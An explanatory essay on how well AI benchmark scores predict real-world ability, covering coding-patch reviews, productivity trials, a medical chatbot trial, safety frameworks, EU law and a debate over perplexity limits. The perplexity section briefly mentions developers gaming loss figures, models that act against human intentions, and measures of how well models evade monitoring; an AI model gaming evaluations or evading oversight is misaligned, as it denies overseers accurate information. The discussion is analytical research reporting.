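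The study is a good way to compare two standards of success because the maintainers and the tests judged the same patches. It can't show how the models would have responded to a maintainer's requests for changes, since each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the code quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026.

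### Were the failed patches really wrong?

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one of the tasks (3.7%). This result seems hard to reconcile with the audit in which OpenAI found serious faults in most of the tasks it examined.

Most of the difference comes from OpenAI auditing only the tasks that its model o3 had trouble with. Unfair tasks are much more common among those than in the benchmark as a whole.

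That doesn't remove the whole discrepancy. METR's models failed about 42% of the tasks on average, which would be about 210 of the full 500. If those included all of OpenAI's roughly 82 faulty tasks, about 39% of the failures would be on faulty tasks, and METR should have found about ten among its 27. But OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular patch deserved to be merged, and a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair. The maintainers also turned down about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, so they would presumably have turned down many working patches that had failed. Applying that rate leaves about four of the ten tasks, and ordinary mistakes in the patches could easily account for most of those.

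The 31 patches were also a small, non-random sample that came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

METR's and OpenAI's findings can therefore both be right. The tests are too strict on a minority of tasks, and on many others they accept patches that a maintainer would not merge. For a model that passes 58% of the tasks, the gap METR found requires the larger correction, while overly strict tests matter more for the strongest models.

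### Experienced developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial for METR that tested whether AI saves developers time, which a maintainer's verdict on a finished patch doesn't show. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

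The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so many people would have expected them to save the developers some time.

Because the trial randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, it is strong evidence that these tools slowed these developers down on this work. But it didn't compare models with different scores, so it is only weak evidence about whether a benchmark ranks models correctly or whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more.

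Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how the projects work. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They were also too optimistic about the tools, which may have led them to use AI where it didn't help. The trial was too small to confirm any one of these causes.

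In early results from a separate test on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. METR's maintainers reported similar problems. Inability to write working code was only part of the problem, since the projects also had many requirements that SWE-bench doesn't check.

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants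 said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, and eight more that take two hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is zero. This example is invented, and real developers withheld only some of their tasks, but it shows why METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put off some developers, and those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR is now redesigning the study.

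### Nineteen days without a higher-scoring model

An ideal test of whether a higher score brings better results at work would take a model away from some people and change nothing else. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

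Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared changes in the share of pull requests merged within seven days between 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone on the same day. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

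Hua takes this as a sign that the benchmark lead didn't carry over to real work, but the merge rate had very little room to rise. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so Fable 5 had about 35% fewer failures. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. Preventing 35% of the remaining failures would have raised the merge rate by only about 2.6 points. Its users also didn't use it for everything. They named it in 82% of the pull requests during its first three days and in 27% after it came back, which lowers the expected rise to about 1.4 points, exactly what Hua found. The interval is so wide that the match is partly luck, but it's clearly impossible to tell from the suspension whether the benchmark lead was useless or carried over in full.

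Hua's second analysis, which is less open to other explanations, follows 1,208 developers who switched to a new Claude model at one of five upgrades in 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, but the switchers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Relative to developers who didn't switch, the change was −1.1 points (interval −3.1 to +0.9). This is evidence against even a small improvement in merge rate, although developers chose when to switch, and a fault in Anthropic's coding tool affected the week after one of the releases. The number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%), so a moderate gain in that number remains possible.

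A merge is also easier to get than it sounds. In a sample of 2,019 of these pull requests, 95% were merged by their author and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, not how long the work took, how difficult it was or whether the code is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to improve software performance. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Failure to merge is ambiguous too. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes and lists failing tests and incomplete work among the causes, but also workflow and timing issues that have little to do with a model's ability.

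Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older models could already handle. If so, Fable 5 may well be better at hard problems, as its score suggests, while its users notice little difference because they rarely give it any. A study of the tasks that developers still do themselves would be a better test of its ability on hard problems.

### Medical advice to members of the public

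Language models can now pass medical licensing exams, and many people consult them about their health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they were considering. Three groups each had a different chatbot to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever it normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

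The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, and read the conversations to find out where things went wrong:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

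In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers after the conversations named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Nearly all of the loss in accuracy at naming conditions occurred in the exchange between the person and the model. Participants often left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16, which helps explain the drop from the first row of the table to the second. The models then suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. About a third of these were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to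 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models chose the correct course of action only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario, so better communication alone couldn't have made them reliable. Participants who used them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

Bean, Payne and colleagues also tested whether exam questions could have predicted these problems. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Across the ten scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated. Part of this may be noise, because some conditions had few questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has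 a standard error of 16 points. With only three models, the trial can't show whether the model with the best exam score helps people most.

Simulated patients were not much better than exams at predicting how real people would do. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios. A benchmark built on such conversations would look more realistic than an exam but would still overstate how well real people do.

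The trial isolates the effect of the human user unusually well because it tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without a user. However, its participants were not ill, and it took place in autumn 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but only another trial with real users could show whether they also ask better questions and give clearer advice.

### Scores that did predict outside results

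In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) found that most of the benchmark scores they examined correlated strongly with human preferences. They paid more than 2,000 people to compare replies from four Llama 2 chat models with replies from GPT-3.5, on over 13,000 prompts and conversations about things like recipes, writing and code. They compared these preferences with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. The old HellaSwag benchmark and several MMLU subjects were among the best predictors.

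People generally rated conversations with models that had higher average scores as better, but they rated these models worse on safety and on responses to prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Ratings for help with language were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks.

This study's four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size alone could explain much of the agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from the other three and usually came close, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample. Their results support using benchmarks to tell a small model from a much larger one of the same kind, but don't show that a two-point lead over a competitor's model matters to users.

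*The RealHumanEval* (2024) studied 243 programmers who worked with models ranging from CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. Higher benchmark scores went with higher productivity, but the differences in productivity were not proportional to the differences in score.

For newer models and other professions, the best evidence is indirect. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. Random assignment kept people from choosing a model to suit their skills or work, a problem that Hua's upgrade analysis could not solve. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released. Merali didn't use benchmark scores, but newer models generally have higher ones, so the result makes it more plausible that large differences in score correspond to something useful.

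Access to any AI raised the average quality grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. When the models worked alone, those trained with more computing power produced better work, but the work people produced with their help did not improve from one generation to the next. Merali concludes that people stopped once the result was good enough. A test of the models alone would have predicted better reports, but users saved time instead. The participants had only a text chat with few tools, so the study probably understates what AI agents can do.

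The most direct recent success is in one well-defined job, code review. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares a fixed test of AI code review tools with a second benchmark that tracks how developers respond to the same tools in everyday use. The two benchmarks ranked the tools in largely the same order. The one partial exception was Qodo, which came fifth on the fixed test and tenth in everyday use, but two thirds of its everyday data came from an outdated version that scored 13 points lower. The tools' F1 scores, which combine how many of a tool's comments are correct with how many of the known problems it finds, differed between the two benchmarks. The fixed test's list of known problems has gaps, so a tool loses marks when it points out a real problem that isn't on the list.

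## How broad scores are used in safety decisions, law and forecasts

Companies and governments have made rules that depend on how capable a model is, so they need to measure capability. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and some developers have published detailed safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. They also explain how test results affect decisions to develop or release a model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

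### A bug-fixing score as a measure of autonomy

In 2024, OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to rate models from Low to Critical in several categories of risk. It could release a model only if the model's ratings, with safeguards in place, were no higher than Medium. In the Model Autonomy category, a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the Medium level.

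OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified for this purpose because it had found that the original SWE-bench underestimated models. Its reviewers judged that 61.1% of the tasks they read had tests that might reject a valid solution, and that 38.3% had vague descriptions. In one scikit-learn task, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact words programmers had agreed on in a later discussion.

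Scores doubled on the cleaned-up benchmark. OpenAI checked whether this was only because easier tasks remained, and found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, as one would expect if the removed tasks had been unfair and not just hard.

Suppose a company decides to add safeguards once a model can fix half of a set of bugs. If a model can fix 60% of them but the tests reject 30% of its correct patches, it scores 42%, and the company would release it without the safeguards. A weak scaffold can also lower the score, and outsiders may build a better one after the release. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to notice a change in ability.

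A score can also be too high if the model remembers fixes from its training data. The company may then restrict a product that poses little danger, or it may trust the model too much, for example by letting it check other systems' code for security flaws because the model did well at fixing bugs.

Even an accurate SWE-bench score is limited evidence of autonomy, because a system that acts on its own for days has to make plans, obtain resources and recover from its mistakes, and a 15-minute Django fix requires little of that. OpenAI acknowledged this by using SWE-bench as one of several measures. In the 2026 audit that led it to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI again warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

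Some tests measure the danger much more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker. These studies are slow and expensive, so a company can't run one on every version of every model, but a broad score can help it decide which versions need one.

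### Benchmarks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Providers must test these models for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and benchmarks are one of the tools for assessing this. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models using criteria in an annex to the Act, which include benchmark results and the model's size, autonomy and number of users.

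The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A broad score suits this comparison fairly well, because the same models come out far ahead or far behind on different benchmarks, and the Commission doesn't need to know what a score of 80% means in absolute terms. But the Commission still needs a further argument that a model as capable as the leaders is a risk to society, since a model could match them at most things and be no help to an attacker.

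If scores are too low, a powerful model escapes the extra duties, and if they are too high, a small company may have to pay for tests that its harmless model doesn't need. The law also gives companies a new reason to influence scores, because a low score can keep a model out of the regulated class, even though a high one helps impress customers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that a review of AI evaluation research by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre identified problems with construct validity, incentives and gaming.

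The benchmark criterion may become more important as training becomes more efficient. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a future model matches the leading models but takes fewer than 10^25 operations to train, the Act's presumption won't apply to it, and the Commission will have to rely on other evidence.

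### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of capability that doesn't use benchmark tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most techniques for building AI only harness the intelligence that a model gains in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict a very large body of text.

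Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, measured on its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

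Loss has the advantage of needing no answer key or hidden tests, which can contain errors. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks have gone out of date. As loss has fallen, models have also become better at mathematics, reasoning and cybersecurity.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where to set it or who would check that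 companies kept to it.

A limit of this kind works only if models with the same perplexity are about equally capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they often aren't. He considers loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code and receive feedback. He compared OpenAI's models on a broad capability score similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

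These differences are large. If the scale works like Epoch's, GPT-4o would score about 21% and o3 about 71% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

Kaplan also objected that companies could easily cheat. Some changes to training can worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions may be hard to tell from honest changes in method. Third, Kaplan worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human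 intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are convincing evidence that loss alone can misrank finished models. The exact size of the gaps is less certain, because Kaplan's standard of comparison is itself a broad score. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks contain problems of this kind, so it may raise benchmark scores more than it raises ability at other work.

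The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already said that omitting later training was a weakness, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Some of these measures relate much more directly than perplexity to the loss of control that the limits are meant to prevent.

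Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, still support a limit on perplexity, even on its own. They think the limit would be incomplete, because better reinforcement learning might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, but it would slow progress and companies could add to it later. A crude measure can be good enough to slow progress if the alternative is no limit at all, but not to certify that every model within the limit is safe.

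### Equal gains in score and equal gains in ability

Kaplan's figures put GPT-4.5 ten points above GPT-4o and o3 twelve points above GPT-4.5. We can't conclude that the second step was slightly bigger, because that would require an interval scale, on which equal differences always stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If one model beats another on a benchmark, it is probably better at the underlying skill, but we can't tell how much better from the size of its lead.

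If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one, raising that chance from 50% to 59% leaves its chance of finishing the job close to zero. Raising it from 90% to 99%, also a nine-point gain, increases the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%. For a researcher who can let the model try a problem ten times and can recognise a correct answer, a rise from 0% to 9% per attempt matters a lot, because it gives a 61% chance of at least one success, while a rise from 90% to 99% makes almost no difference.

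Errors in the answer key also distort gains by making recent progress look smaller. According to Understanding AI, MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Faulty questions keep a model from legitimately scoring above about 93%, so GPT-4 was about seven points below the ceiling and GPT-4.1 about three. The latest gain was under four points, but it closed more than half of the remaining gap.

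This matters a lot for forecasts, because anyone who extends a trend has to choose a scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 60% now:

| What stays constant each year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| The gain in percentage points | 80% | 100% |
| The gain on a scale like Epoch's | 77% | 88% |
| The share of failures eliminated | 73% | 82% |

All three rules fit the two known scores exactly. Their predictions for next year are nearly the same, but two years ahead, one rule predicts a perfect score and another predicts that almost a fifth of the tasks will remain unsolved.

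The same problem affects the best-known charts of AI progress. Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Epoch's straight line also depends on a convention, because it uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into capability, and other curves can fit the scores equally well. Another reasonable curve would change the gaps between particular models but probably not the overall trend.

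A government may prepare too late if it mistakes a levelling curve of scores for a real slowdown, or rush into rules for systems that don't arrive on time if it takes a steep curve literally. A safer approach is to forecast a specific event, such as the year a model will first complete a named kind of project without help. Judging whether that forecast came true won't depend on the scale, but a forecaster who extends a trend to get the date still has to choose a scale.

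### When sceptics rely on a bad benchmark

Sceptics can also read too much into a benchmark by treating its faults as evidence that AI lacks the ability being tested. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say human intelligence deals with open-ended situations that keep changing in ways past data can't capture, so no system trained on past data can reproduce it. When others cite rising benchmark scores, they point to contamination and faulty tests, using SWE-bench as their main example.

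This is a legitimate reply, because an unreliable score can't refute their theory. But they then write of "this inability to cope with novel situations" as though the faults had established it, and that doesn't follow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain kind of work. If capable models get a high score 90% of the time, and incapable ones get one 60% of the time because of contamination, a high score raises the estimate to 60%, so it is still weak evidence of the ability. If the benchmark is worthless, the estimate stays at 50%. Only a result that incapable models are more likely to produce than capable ones can lower it.

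Whether a flaw raises or lowers scores also matters. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited were flawed, in many cases because the tests rejected correct solutions. Such tests make models look worse than they are. Contamination makes them look better, but the experiments that removed likely contaminated tasks found only a modest effect for the strongest systems.

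Landgrebe and Smith also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release. They say Pro uses code that is not publicly available and acknowledge that its harder tasks explain some of the gap. But OpenAI gives almost the same early score for Pro's public tasks, so the comparison does not test public code against hidden code. By October 2026, when Landgrebe and Smith wrote, the best score on the public tasks had passed 80%. Memorization may account for part of the rise, but the low early score was a poor guide to how models would soon perform.

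A low score can also be misleading at the time it is measured, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Newer models have since solved nearly all of those games, which are at least a small test of coping with something new. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a game is still a closed world, unlike a company or a city. The games therefore leave their claim about open-ended situations untested. They also concede that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scores reflect little more than training data.

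### Where a rough ranking is enough

Some decisions need only a rough ranking of the models. A company choosing a model for its programmers can use broad scores to cut forty candidates to four, then try those four on its own recent work. If the shortlist is slightly wrong, the company pays a little too much or misses a marginally better product. Skipping the trial is riskier, because the leading models often have nearly the same score. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning they could hardly separate the top models. Newer benchmarks were only somewhat better. The rate was 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old.

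Broad scores can also reliably show whether this year's models are better than those of three years ago, since a gap that large appears on almost every benchmark. Safety teams can rely on them too when deciding which models to examine first. If a team sets a low threshold for testing, a score that is too high leads to some unnecessary testing, and a score that is slightly too low does no harm. The team still needs another way to identify dangerous specialised models, because a system trained mainly on biology could be dangerous in that field but have an unremarkable average score.

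## How to make and report a claim that the evidence supports

A rough ranking is enough to shortlist models, but it doesn't establish what a model can do. To make scores support statements about ability, researchers have proposed stricter ways to build tests, ways to match a claim to its evidence, and a method for predicting success on particular tasks.

### Building a test around a stated ability

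After reviewing 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and tried them out on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The main ones work as steps:

1. Define the ability and say what the definition leaves out. GSM8K's makers describe it as grade-school problems in basic arithmetic that are useful for probing informal reasoning. If experts disagree about a term, it helps to state what doesn't count. Repeating a memorised answer, for example, is not reasoning.

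2. Measure the parts separately. GSM8K's difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model that fails a problem may have misread it or reasoned badly. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

3. Draw tasks from a stated population, either at random or at random within each part of it. Ready-made questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Students sit the American mathematics exam AIME without a calculator, so its numbers are easy to work with by hand, and a good score is weak evidence about problems with large numbers.

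4. Control for unrelated demands. An arithmetic slip can spoil a well-reasoned answer, so GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let models answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 5, which the scoring program then works out. If a test needs a strict answer format, its makers can test that skill on its own or allow another try.

5. Quantify uncertainty, especially in comparisons. Suppose model A solves 410 of 500 tasks and model B solves 400. If A alone solves 20 tasks and B alone solves 10, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points, so the two may be equally good.

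6. Justify the interpretation. The makers should explain why the tasks and scoring fit the definition, compare the results with those of similar tests, and read the wrong answers to see whether a lack of the ability caused them. GSM8K came without such an error analysis.

Bean and colleagues also advise keeping some questions secret, so that testers can later check whether models have learned the public ones. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning needs a clearer argument.

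These recommendations rest on expert judgement. One researcher drafted them after reading 50 of the articles and the reviewers' notes on all 445, and the team refined them over five meetings. The team did not test whether benchmarks that follow the steps better predict results outside the test, but some steps have support from elsewhere. For example, when engineers added missing requirements to the instructions in SWE-bench Pro, models solved a task that every earlier system had failed.

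### Matching the evidence to the claim

Most people who interpret a benchmark score had no part in building the benchmark. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, therefore start from the claim. They ask whether it concerns a criterion, which is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a construct such as reasoning. Then they ask whether the test measured that same thing. The wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim asserts, the more evidence the claim needs. Someone might draw any of these conclusions from a high score on GPQA:

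| Claim | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The questions cover those fields fairly, and the result holds for other questions of this type |
| It would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | Also, GPQA scores predict results in such exams |
| It can diagnose patients accurately | GPQA scores predict correct diagnoses, or good evidence links scientific reasoning to medical reasoning |
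| It has a general ability to reason | Scores agree with other measures of reasoning, and don't merely reflect knowledge or memory |

A score that doesn't support the last claim may still support the first. Salaudeen and colleagues think critics often overlook this when they reject a benchmark for not measuring what its makers intended.

They also depart from Messick, who treated all validity evidence as evidence about a construct. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict accuracy on textbook linear algebra, people can use them to predict it without settling what mathematical reasoning is. This is sensible for a buyer who only needs the prediction, but a prediction that no theory explains can fail without warning. For instance, if developers began to train heavily on olympiad problems, olympiad scores might rise while textbook accuracy stayed the same.

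Claims about constructs need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI research still lacks an explicit one. Researchers may also have no established standard to compare their tests with, even where the stakes are high. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to evidence that people could lose control of AI agents, but leaves out criterion validity because no such standard exists.

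The amount of evidence should also depend on the possible harm. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that decision-makers set in advance how much risk they will accept. They would ask for independent replication before relying on a model's reasoning in medical triage, but not in a puzzle game. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a regulatory version called a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. The model's provider would supply evidence of the model's capabilities, and the organisation deploying it would have to show that this evidence applies to its own work. Unlike in an average, strong evidence on one point could not make up for a serious gap on another. Both proposals still require someone to judge how much evidence is enough.

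### Predicting success from what a task demands

A method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, offers a more direct link between test results and new tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. Two of the 18, how long the task would take a person and how unusual it is, aren't abilities. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

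GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. Agreement between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then estimate a model's abilities from its answers. For knowledge of natural sciences, they keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

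The 18 abilities form a profile, which anyone can compare with the demands of a new task. Suppose there were only four abilities, and a model had levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues used past results to train a small statistical program for each model, which estimated the model's chance of success from the 19 ratings. They compared this method with two others that used the text of the question instead. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers.

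| What the program had to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Each figure measures how well a program separates successes from failures (guessing would score 0.5), averaged over 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. On new benchmarks, ADeLe's probabilities were also closer to actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

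ADeLe's advantage on new benchmarks varied by model, however. For GPT-4o, ADeLe scored 0.83 and the fine-tuned model 0.74. For o1, which reasons at length before it answers, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. Today's leading models are more like o1 in this respect, so the average probably overstates how much better ADeLe would distinguish their successes from their failures. ADeLe's probabilities for o1 were still much more realistic than the fine-tuned model's.

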